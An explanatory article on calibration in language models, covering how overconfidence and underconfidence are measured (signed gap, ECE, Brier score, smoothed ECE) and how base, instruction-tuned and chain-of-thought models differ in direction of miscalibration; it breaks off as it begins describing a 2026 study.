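# Overconfidence and Underconfidence in Instruction-Tuned and Chain-of-Thought Language Models

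## What does it mean for a language model to be overconfident or underconfident?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It can answer a question and also give a number for how likely the answer is to be right. A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, and underconfident if it is lower. Suppose one model answers a hundred questions, reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 75 right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If another model answers the same questions, reports 60% confidence every time and gets 95 right, it is underconfident by 35 points. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it is +15 points for the first model and −35 for the second.

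Overconfidence and underconfidence describe a difference between confidence and accuracy, not a state of mind. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, borrow this measure from psychology, where researchers use it to compare how sure people are with how often they are right. It works for anything that gives answers with confidences attached, as long as someone can mark the answers right or wrong.

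### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the frequency of right answers. When a calibrated model gives 80%, it is right 80% of the time; when it gives 30%, it is right 30% of the time. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to report better confidence, uses the standard condition. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, it reads

$$P(c = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

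For a model to be calibrated, its confidence has to match its accuracy at each level of confidence, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average. For example, a model might give 90% confidence to fifty answers and get 35 right, then give 60% to another fifty and get 40 right. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so the signed gap is zero, but it is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and underconfident by 20 points in the second.

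A single answer cannot be well or badly calibrated. If a model gives 90% confidence to an answer that turns out to be wrong, that may be the one miss in ten expected at that confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, states that confidence "does not certify any single case". Small sets of answers have the same problem to a lesser degree. A model that gives 90% confidence to each of ten answers and gets seven right looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance.

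Whether a model is overconfident also depends on the questions used to test it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that the definition of calibration depends on a distribution of questions, which in practice means the test set the researchers chose, such as trivia or school mathematics. A model could be calibrated on the trivia and overconfident on the mathematics, so a claim that a model is overconfident is incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

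### Base models, post-training and reasoning

The kind of model that gave the answers also matters. A base model comes from the first and largest stage of training, in which developers train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well produce "What is the capital of Germany?" To get answers from a base model, researchers usually put a few solved examples before the question, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation.

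Post-training is all training after that stage. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. In preference training, they use pairs of responses labeled with the one people preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task and developers reward the attempts that score well, for instance because a program finds that the final answer matches a known answer.

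An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have post-trained to follow requests. It usually works in a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's request from the reply. During the fine-tuning stage, the model still learns to predict tokens, but *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) explains that only its errors on the reply count towards the training penalty.

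A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write such steps by including a few worked solutions in the prompt. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), an instruction as short as "Let's think step by step" can have the same effect.

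A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write long chains of thought by default. Well-known early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference from ordinary instruction-tuned models less to the length of the chain than to its contents: alternative approaches, checks, and backtracking from failed approaches. The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) alternates fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the part aimed at reasoning as using fixed rules that reward a correct answer, the required format and a consistent language. Other developers skip most of this and train a model to imitate the chains of an existing reasoning model.

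Chain of thought is a way of answering, while a reasoning model is a product of training, though the two are easily confused. Even a base model can use chain of thought if the examples in its prompt include written-out reasoning. Some models blur the distinction. Qwen3, one of the models Yoon and colleagues examine, has a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and the user switches between them through the prompt.

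### Three readings of confidence

So far, "confidence" has meant a number that the model reports. Researchers also measure it in two other ways. The following example uses an easy question and invented figures to show how these measures differ.

Answer-token probability comes from inside the model, which computes a probability for every possible next token before writing one. Suppose the question "What is the capital of France?" is multiple-choice, with the options (A) Rome, (B) Paris and (C) Berlin, so that the whole answer is one letter. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.85, its confidence in Paris is 85%. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this format and required the options to appear in the prompt before the model picks one, because otherwise the probability spreads over different wordings of the same answer.

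When a question is open-ended, the model might give the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability that its first token is "Paris" leaves out the other two wordings. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply doesn't help much, because the product shrinks as the reply grows, which makes the model look less confident in a full sentence just because it is longer. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, follow the common practice of correcting for length, but this correction doesn't account for the different wordings.

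Chan and colleagues argue that we cannot assume a base model's output is an attempt at the right answer. A textbook may print a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, so a base model that puts a wrong letter after "Answer:" may be reproducing that pattern. This is a serious objection to claims about how well base models reason. We can still measure their calibration, because that only requires checking whether their probabilities match the frequency of right answers.

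To measure answer frequency, researchers ask the model the same open question many times, sampling each reply from its probabilities. They handle the wording problem by grouping replies that mean the same, and take the largest group's share of all replies as the confidence. For example, suppose ten runs give "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" twice, "The capital of France is Paris" once, "Rome" twice and "Berlin" once. Seven of the ten replies mean Paris, so the confidence is 70%.

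Another language model usually merges the replies that mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues use a strong model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer. Lamb and colleagues use a smaller model to judge whether two replies imply each other, and they warn that models used this way frequently treat "20" and "twenty" as different answers. Unless corrected, this error splits the most common answer in two and makes the model being tested look less confident than it is. Questions with several right answers have the same effect even when the replies are merged correctly. A model asked to name a city in France could split its replies evenly among Paris, Lyon and Marseille, always be right, and have a measured confidence of 33%.

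Stated confidence is the simplest to obtain because the prompt asks the model for it. Michael and colleagues had models give a number from 0 to 1 for every option of a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the numbers if they did not add up to 1. Yoon and colleagues instead offered ten bands, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris" followed by "0.95". This method needs only one run and no access to the model's internals, so it is convenient for commercial models. But the 0.95 is text that the model generated token by token, and nothing in the procedure makes it agree with the 0.85 on the letter "B" or with the seven runs in ten.

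The same model has given 85%, 70% and 95% for Paris. Suppose it gave those three figures for every question in a similar set and was right on 80% of them in each format. It would be overconfident by 5 percentage points on its answer-token probability, underconfident by 10 on its answer frequency and overconfident by 15 on its stated confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues use a measure called P(True), which falls between the first reading and the last. The model first answers a question, then sees the question again with the proposed answer and is asked whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". Because the verdict is a single letter however long the answer is, different wordings of the same answer no longer split the probability. The number still comes from the model's probabilities rather than from a figure it writes out. In one version, the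 prompt also lists several other answers the model gave to the same question, for comparison. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) classifies this kind of self-evaluation as a separate family, alongside probability, consistency and verbalized confidence (its names for the three readings above).

Another way to combine stated confidence with token probabilities appears in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The model gives its confidence as "0." followed by a digit, and the researchers record the probability of each possible digit instead of using the one it writes. Each digit stands for the midpoint of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95. If the model puts 0.6 on the digit 9 and 0.4 on the digit 8, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91.

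### Accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is different from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right, regardless of the model's confidence. The underconfident model in the opening example, with 95 right answers, is much more accurate than the overconfident one but worse calibrated. A model that gets 30 out of 100 answers right and gives each answer 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong.

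Discrimination is a model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence. Its usual measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

Lamb and colleagues use two answers, one wrong and one right, to show that good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. If the model gives both answers a confidence of 0.5, its confidence equals its accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores can't be used to tell which answer is wrong. If it gives 0.9 to the wrong answer and 0.99 to the right one, it ranks them perfectly but is badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 94.5% against an accuracy of 50%.

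The two models from the opening have no discrimination, since each gives the same confidence to every answer. If the first model reported 75% instead of 90%, it would be perfectly calibrated on those hundred questions, but its confidence still wouldn't help identify the 25 wrong answers. *CALIBER* warns that a model that always reports its average accuracy can look well calibrated while giving no information about where its errors are. Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidences, so shifting them all up or down by the same amount changes the degree of overconfidence without changing discrimination.

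### Why the direction matters in use

People who deploy a language model often set a confidence threshold. They release answers above it without review and have a person check the rest. Suppose a firm applies an 80% threshold to the two models from the opening.

The overconfident model reports 90% confidence in each of its hundred answers, so all of them pass, including 25 errors. A manager who trusted the 90% would have expected ten. None of the underconfident model's answers pass, so reviewers read all hundred to catch five mistakes, when a calibrated 95% would have released the whole batch. Michael and colleagues describe the same two failures in individual users, who may trust faulty outputs or doubt accurate ones. A system that acts on its own also has a threshold, so overconfidence leads it to act when it should have stopped, and underconfidence leads it to stop when it could have gone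 ahead.

Which failure is worse depends on the job. An undetected error in a drug dose is worse than an hour of needless checking, but for routine photo tagging the reverse is probably true. The firm would also have to raise its threshold for the first model and lower it for the second. The expected calibration error, a common summary that averages the size of the mismatch and ignores its sign, is 15 points for the first model and 35 for the second. From those figures alone, the firm could tell that both models need attention, but not which way to move the threshold for each.

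## How do calibration plots and error measures show the direction?

A calibration plot shows how often a model is right at each level of confidence. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, trace it to tables like the one Hallenbeck published in 1920, which covered six months of rain forecasts. For each interval of forecast probability, such as 10–20%, the table gave the share of those days on which rain fell. Later researchers turned such tables into graphs, which machine learning researchers adopted under the name "reliability diagram".

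### Building and reading the plot

A calibration plot starts from a set of answers, each with a confidence between 0 and 1 and a mark of right or wrong. The answers are sorted by confidence into bins, for instance ten bins of equal width. Each bin gives one point, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy, the share of right answers, on the vertical axis. For example, if 40 answers have confidences between 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.86, and 30 of them are right, their point is at (0.86, 0.75).

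On the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), accuracy equals confidence. A point below the diagonal shows overconfidence and a point above it shows underconfidence. The point at (0.86, 0.75) is 11 percentage points below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident by that much when its confidence is around 86%. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) turns this reading into a definition. With c = 1 for a right answer, the error at confidence level p is

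$$\Delta_p = p - P(c = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p),$$

which is positive where the model is overconfident and negative where it is underconfident.

Some plots place each point at the middle of its bin rather than at the mean confidence, which can reverse the apparent direction. Suppose every answer in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 has a confidence of 0.99 and 97% are right, so the model is overconfident by 2 points. A point at the middle of the bin, 0.95, would lie above the diagonal and suggest underconfidence. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends using the mean for this reason.

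The calibration curve has to be read with a histogram of the confidences, because a bin with five answers gets the same size of marker as a bin with five hundred. Suppose a model gives 900 of its 1,000 answers a mean confidence of 0.96 and gets 86% of them right. It gives the other 100 a mean confidence of 0.35 and gets 75% right. The model is overconfident by 5 percentage points overall, because 90% of its answers are in the first group, whose marker is 10 points below the diagonal. But the most noticeable marker on the plot is the smaller group's, which is 40 points above the diagonal.

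Nakkiran and colleagues put this information on the plot itself, with two histograms along the bottom, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. If the two have the same shape, confidence does little to separate errors from correct answers. A black cross marks the model's mean confidence and overall accuracy. It is the quickest guide to net direction, since its horizontal coordinate minus its vertical one is the signed gap. The curve is thicker where there are more answers. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes thickness alone as hard to read when comparing methods and uses a separate density plot laid over the curve instead.

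If the curve crosses the diagonal, the model is overconfident at some levels of confidence and underconfident at others. A curve flatter than the diagonal starts above it and ends below it, which means the model's confidences are too spread out. Its 60% answers are right more than 60% of the time, and its 95% answers are right less than 95% of the time. When the curve is steeper, the confidences are too close together. In both cases, the net direction depends on how many answers are on each side of the crossing, so it can change with the mix of questions even if the curve doesn't.

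### Four formulas, one with a sign

A plot is hard to compare across dozens of models, so researchers usually reduce it to a number. Let there be n answers, where answer i has confidence pᵢ and cᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Bin m holds nₘ answers, with mean confidence conf(m) and accuracy acc(m). The four measures that matter most here are

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(m) - \text{acc}(m)\bigr|$$

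$$\text{maximum calibration error} = \max_m \bigl|\text{conf}(m) - \text{acc}(m)\bigr|$$

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (p_i - c_i) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. The maximum calibration error is the largest distance in any bin. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each confidence and its outcome, so it needs no bins.

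Absolute values and squares remove the sign, so only the signed gap shows direction. Three invented models illustrate this, each with half its answers in a high-confidence group and half in a low-confidence group.

| Model | Confidence (high, low group) | Accuracy (high, low group) | ECE | Maximum calibration error | Brier score | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.228 | +0.15 |
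| B | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.160 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0 |

Model A is overconfident by 15 points in both groups, and model B is underconfident by 15 points in both. Model C is overconfident by 15 points in its high-confidence group and underconfident by 15 points in its low-confidence group. ECE and the maximum calibration error are both 15 points for all three models.

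Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel and leave a signed gap of zero. Subtracting 0.15 from every confidence would fix model A, and adding 0.15 would fix model B. Model C has a signed gap of zero, but its high confidences need to come down and its low ones go up until all of them are 0.75.

The Brier score does differ between the models, but not because of direction. If a group has confidence p and accuracy a, its Brier score is

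$$a(1-p)^2 + (1-a)p^2 = (p-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The term (p − a)² is the squared calibration error, which is 0.0225 for every group in the table. The rest of the Brier score depends only on accuracy, and Model B scores best because it is right more often. At 50% accuracy, confidences of 0.65 and 0.35 give the same Brier score, though the first is too high and the second too low.

The formula also shows that the penalty is smallest when p equals a. The Brier score is therefore a proper loss, which means it is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. ECE isn't a proper loss, since a model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero. The two measures can therefore rank versions of a model differently. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) altered activity inside the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to lower its stated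 confidence on factual questions. Before any change, the model's ECE was 0.570 and its Brier score was 0.495. One intervention lowered the ECE to 0.018 and the Brier score to 0.161. Another gave a better Brier score, 0.146, but a worse ECE, 0.063.

### Recovering the part that cancels

The signed gap can never be larger in size than ECE, and the two match only when every bin errs in the same direction. A published ECE and signed gap are therefore enough to work out how much error there is on each side. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. In terms of bins, these are

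$$\text{over} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\max\bigl(\text{conf}(m) - \text{acc}(m),\, 0\bigr)$$

$$\text{under} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\max\bigl(\text{acc}(m) - \text{conf}(m),\, 0\bigr).$$

ECE is the sum of the overconfident and underconfident parts, and the signed gap is the overconfident part minus the underconfident part. The overconfident part therefore equals (ECE + signed gap)/2, and the underconfident part equals (ECE − signed gap)/2. For Model C, each part is 0.075.

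Results from Michael and colleagues show how much this matters for real models. In their LifeEval test, a model guesses how long a person of a given age and sex will live, and states how likely the guess is to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. Llama-3.1-70B had a mean confidence of 72.0% and a score of 53.5%. Its signed gap of +18.5 points matches its ECE of 0.185, so practically all of its error was overconfidence. GPT-4o had a signed gap of +5.3 points and an ECE of 0.085, which works out at 6.9 points of overconfidence and 1.6 of underconfidence. For GPT-o3, mean confidence was 54.1% and the score was 54.2%. On the signed gap alone it looks perfect, but its ECE was 0.029, split almost evenly between the two directions. (That is still a small error, and far smaller than Llama's.)

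*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), an evaluation of Bayesian deep learning, proposes a signed version of ECE. It argues that cancellation between overconfidence and underconfidence is rarely a problem, because most of the models it tested erred in one direction on nearly all predictions, but it still reports the signed and unsigned figures together. Reporting both seems right for language models too, because the second figure takes almost no extra work and GPT-o3 is an exception to the one-direction pattern.

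Readers comparing papers also have to check the order of subtraction, because the same "+0.10" can mean overconfidence in one paper and underconfidence in another. Michael and colleagues subtract accuracy from confidence, so a positive figure means overconfidence, as it does here. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a positive figure there means underconfidence. The Net Calibration Error in *Overconfidence is Key* (2024), which tests language and vision-language models, uses the same order. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) has a Miscalibration Score with the same purpose, and Lane lists it under a formula that also subtracts confidence from accuracy.

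### Smoothed ECE

Because ECE groups answers into bins, a tiny change in confidence can move answers across a bin edge and make ECE jump. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to each of 100 answers and gets 50 right, so that its ECE is zero. If its confidence then falls to 0.499 on the 50 right answers and rises to 0.501 on the 50 wrong ones, a bin edge at 0.5 separates the two groups. Accuracy is 100% in one bin and 0% in the other, and ECE goes from zero to about 0.50. The same jump occurs without bins, when only answers with identical confidence are grouped. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, work out mathematically where such jumps occur.

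Smoothed ECE, the measure that Błasiok and Nakkiran propose, replaces the bins with a weighted average. To estimate accuracy at some confidence t, it uses all the answers but gives the most weight to those with confidence close to t:

$$\hat{\mu}(t) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, p_i)\, c_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, p_i)}.$$

The kernel K is a bell-shaped function that shrinks as the distance between t and pᵢ grows, and the bandwidth σ sets how fast. The bell is reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range of possible confidences. In the example above, answers at 0.499 and 0.501 get almost the same weight at every t, so with an ordinary bandwidth the estimated accuracy stays near 50% and the error near zero.

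The error itself is again an average distance from the diagonal, with the smoothed density of confidences δ̂(t) in place of the bin shares:

$$\int_0^1 |\hat{\mu}(t) - t|\,\hat{\delta}(t)\,dt.$$

The final version of the measure smooths the differences cᵢ − pᵢ rather than the marks cᵢ. Błasiok and Nakkiran show that this behaves better mathematically, and the two versions give nearly the same result at the bandwidth they recommend.

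Smoothing still requires choosing a bandwidth, which plays the same role as bin width. Błasiok and Nakkiran provide a procedure that chooses it from the data and smooths more when the calibration error is larger. Nakkiran and colleagues instead fix it at 0.05, which makes their results easier to compare with an ordinary ECE on bins of that width but gives somewhat weaker guarantees. The two kinds of ECE aren't interchangeable. On Błasiok and Nakkiran's illustrative data, ECE is 0.161 with 15 bins and 0.138 with smoothing, with an uncertainty of 0.016.

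Smoothed ECE takes an absolute value, so it doesn't show the direction either. Opposite errors at nearly the same confidence can also cancel, as they can within a bin.

### Why ECE tends to fall as accuracy rises

A model's accuracy limits how overconfident it can be. A model that gets 70% of answers right can have a signed gap of at most 30 points, which it reaches by giving 100% confidence to every answer. In general, the largest possible signed gap is one minus accuracy.

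A model's calibration can appear to improve without the model getting any better at judging its answers. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is 45 points on a hard test where it gets 50% right, 25 points on a test where it gets 70% right, and 5 points on one where it gets 90% right.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found this pattern in the stated confidence of four reasoning models. Across their question sets, ECE fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They attribute this to confidence staying high regardless of accuracy, and warn that near-perfect scores mask overconfidence. So a low ECE on an easy benchmark is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on a harder one. Nakkiran and colleagues instead compared models, using six combinations of model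 type and answer style. Among the overconfident combinations, they found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what follows from the cap.

An error is easier to interpret when compared with its cap. Two overconfident models might both have an ECE of 20 points, one with 40% accuracy and the other with 80%. The less accurate model could have been overconfident by as much as 60 points. The more accurate one is at its cap of 20 points, so it assigns 100% confidence to every answer, including the wrong ones.

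The cap applies only to overconfidence. A model can get every answer right and still have a large calibration error if its confidence is low. Underconfidence has a different limit in multiple-choice tests. If a model's confidences in four options add up to 100%, its favored option gets at least 25%, so its overall underconfidence can't exceed its accuracy minus 25 percentage points. If its accuracy is below 25%, it can only be overconfident overall.

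### Choices that change the result

The number of bins matters because errors cancel inside a bin just as they do in the signed gap. With a single bin, ECE is the size of the signed gap, so Model C would have an ECE of 0 instead of 0.15. Most researchers use 10, 15 or 20 bins, largely by habit, though Lane cites a test on 5,000 data points in which the best number was 14.

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains that bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of answers. Equal widths leave some bins nearly empty when a model is mostly confident. Equal numbers avoid this, but where answers are scarce they can produce a bin wide enough to include confidences of both 0.2 and 0.6. Lane reports that bins with equal numbers of answers generally give less biased estimates.

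Stated confidence is harder to bin because models, like people, often give round numbers. On LifeEval, four of the six chat models that Michael and colleagues tested gave a rounded figure every time. If hundreds of answers have a confidence of exactly 0.9 and two bins meet at 0.9, all of those answers go into whichever bin includes that edge. The researchers put answers with a confidence of exactly 1 in a separate, eleventh bin.

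A bin with few answers can look miscalibrated by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model has ten answers at 90% confidence in a bin, their measured accuracy will differ from 90% by about 7 points on average. With a thousand answers, the average difference is under 1 point. ECE counts differences in either direction as error, so it tends to fall as the test set grows, even if the model stays the same. The signed gap is also noisy in small samples, but chance doesn't bias it toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

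In practice, bins can hold very few answers. After removing unusable items, Michael and colleagues had 86 logical-reasoning questions left, or about eight per bin for each model. Small bins distort the maximum calibration error most because it depends on a single bin, and Mei and colleagues note that the worst bin in their data usually held one answer or a handful. Error bars can help, but *Overconfidence is Key* uses the Wald interval, a common approximation whose width shrinks to zero when every answer in a bin is right, even if there are only three.

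Researchers also have to decide whether to score only the option the model chose or every option. They usually score only the chosen option. Scoring every option checks more of the model's probabilities, which is useful if a less likely option would be dangerous to overlook. But the signed gap is then always zero, because the confidences on each question add up to 1 and exactly one option is right, so mean confidence equals mean accuracy. The gap therefore can't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

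Suppose a model answers four-option questions, always gives 0.95 to its choice and splits the remaining 0.05 equally among the other options. It is right 80% of the time. If only the chosen option is scored, the model is overconfident by 15 points. If every option is scored, the plot gains a second point near the bottom left, above the diagonal, because the rejected options are right more often than their confidence implies. That point looks like underconfidence, but it reflects the same error, since the excess probability on the chosen option is missing from the others. The signed gap is then zero, and ECE halves to 7.5 points because three quarters of the scored options have small probabilities and small errors.

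The last choice is which answers to include. Researchers who worry about confident mistakes sometimes compute ECE on wrong answers only, as Mei and colleagues do in one part of their study. Accuracy on those answers is zero, so ECE equals mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 70% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of 0.70 on its wrong answers and look overconfident, while on its right answers alone it would look underconfident by 30 points. Mean confidence on wrong answers can still show, for example, whether a change in training has made a model more confident in its mistakes, but it can't establish that the model is overconfident. Zhao and colleagues use confidently wrong answers to find the parts of the network that inflate confidence, then compute ECE and the Brier score on the full dataset.

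## Which combinations of model and answer style are overconfident, and which underconfident?

In the widest comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple measured confidence by answer frequency, the share of repeated replies that give the most common answer. Base models were close to calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a full sentence. Instruction-tuned models were mostly overconfident. When base models wrote out a chain of thought before answering mathematics questions, they became underconfident. Instruction-tuned models that wrote out a chain of thought were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on competition problems.

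### How the experiment worked

Nakkiran and colleagues tested more than 60 open models with roughly 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers in a network that training adjusts). Nearly all belong to the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. (The paper's text has "Gemini", but its lists of models show Gemma, Google's open family.) The test includes the base versions of most of the instruction-tuned models.

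The questions came from four datasets. GSM8K contains school word problems, while OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mainly of competition-level problems generated from an older collection. TriviaQA covers trivia, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that its makers selected to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. All the questions are open-ended, not multiple-choice. The researchers drew 10,000 questions at random from each dataset, or used all of them if there were fewer.

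Every prompt started with five solved examples that set the answer style. In one GSM8K example, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The short answer is "72", and the sentence answer is "Natalia sold 72 clips in April and May combined." The chain-of-thought answer shows the calculation, halving 48 to get 24 and adding that to 48, before giving 72. Instruction-tuned models received the examples in their chat format, with explicit instructions about the form of the answer.

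For each question, the researchers sampled 50 replies and merged those with the same meaning. On the math questions, a program extracted the final number from short answers and chains of thought, while a language model extracted it from full-sentence answers. On the factual questions, a language model also judged whether two answers matched, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" would count as the same answer.

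Each question then had a single confidence value and counted as right if its most common answer was right.

The researchers used chain of thought only on the two mathematics sets. Each model therefore had up to ten evaluations, three on each mathematics set and two on each factual set. The total across all models was more than 650.

### The direction in each configuration

| Configuration | GSM8K | OpenMathInstruct-2 | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
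|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | near the diagonal | near the diagonal | near the diagonal | near the diagonal |
| Base, full sentence | near the diagonal | near the diagonal | near the diagonal | near the diagonal |
| Base, chain of thought | underconfident | underconfident | not tested | not tested |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | mostly overconfident | mostly overconfident | mostly overconfident | mostly overconfident |
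| Instruction-tuned, full sentence | mostly overconfident | mostly overconfident | mostly overconfident | mostly overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | underconfident | overconfident | not tested | not tested |

The configurations in the top two rows gave the most uniform results. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted from how base models are trained that these configurations would be calibrated, and nearly all of the individual plots showed that they were. Calibration differed little between one-word and full-sentence answers, even though the researchers had varied the wording of the example sentences to encourage varied replies.

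Base models were underconfident on the two math datasets when they reasoned first but were calibrated when they answered without reasoning, so the subject alone can't explain the underconfidence. When they reasoned on GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the replies than its accuracy would justify. No configuration was underconfident on TriviaQA or SimpleQA, but neither was tested with chain of thought, so we don't know whether reasoning would also make base models underconfident on trivia.

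Instruction-tuned models are not always overconfident. In the November 2025 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues write that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" calibration, and the later version, for ICLR 2026, extends the claim to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. They describe their plots more mildly, saying that many of the instruction-tuned settings are miscalibrated and typically overconfident. This implies that some are well calibrated, and on GSM8K with chain of thought, miscalibration is usually toward underconfidence.

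### How much models differ within a configuration

The size of the calibration error varies much more among instruction-tuned models than among base models that answer directly. Three Qwen3 models show the difference between configurations on OpenMathInstruct-2. The figures are smoothed ECE, which doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the table above shows the direction.

| Model | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, chain of thought | Instruction-tuned, short | Instruction-tuned, sentence | Instruction-tuned, chain of thought |
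|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

Chain of thought raised the calibration error of the base versions from about 2 points to about 21, but it was the best calibrated of the three styles for the instruction-tuned versions, with an average error of about 13 points against 50 for full sentences. Nakkiran and colleagues summarize their result as chain of thought breaking calibration, but in these three models it did so only for the base versions, since the instruction-tuned versions were already badly calibrated without it.

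The three short-answer errors of about 0.95 are weak evidence about how overconfident Qwen3 is. Because accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be, these models must have been right on only about 5% of the questions while giving almost the same answer every time. That could be a real failure to do competition mathematics in one step, but the result would look the same if the program had extracted the same meaningless text from every reply. The researchers also report that some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word. The researchers discarded replies with more than about 15 characters before the first line break, so the short-answer figures depend on the replies that were left.

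Instruction-tuned models can differ widely in calibration error on the same dataset, so knowing that a model is instruction-tuned is not enough to predict its error. Mistral's Ministral-8B had errors of 0.017, 0.020 and 0.138 across the three answer styles, so in two of them it was as well calibrated as a typical base model. The larger Mistral-Large had errors of 0.185, 0.186 and 0.310.

### Does a more capable model have a smaller error?

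Developers often don't disclose training details, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for a model's size, data and compute. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

Earlier researchers, including Kadavath and colleagues, found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But they measured answer-token probability, so the two results don't contradict each other. A small model may put the wrong probability on the letter "B" but still have answer frequencies that match its accuracy on open questions.

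In the other configurations, too, accuracy had little relation to the error apart from the cap on overconfidence. The one exception was that the error of underconfident configurations tended to shrink as models approached perfect accuracy, though Nakkiran and colleagues are unsure whether this pattern is robust. In the three Qwen3 models above, the error of the instruction-tuned version with chain of thought rises with size, from 0.099 to 0.154, but three models from one family are too few to show a trend.

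### Tests from 2026

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used almost the same measure of confidence on newer commercial models. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 replies per question at the same sampling setting as the Apple team. They tested three OpenAI models, which from smallest to largest are GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999.

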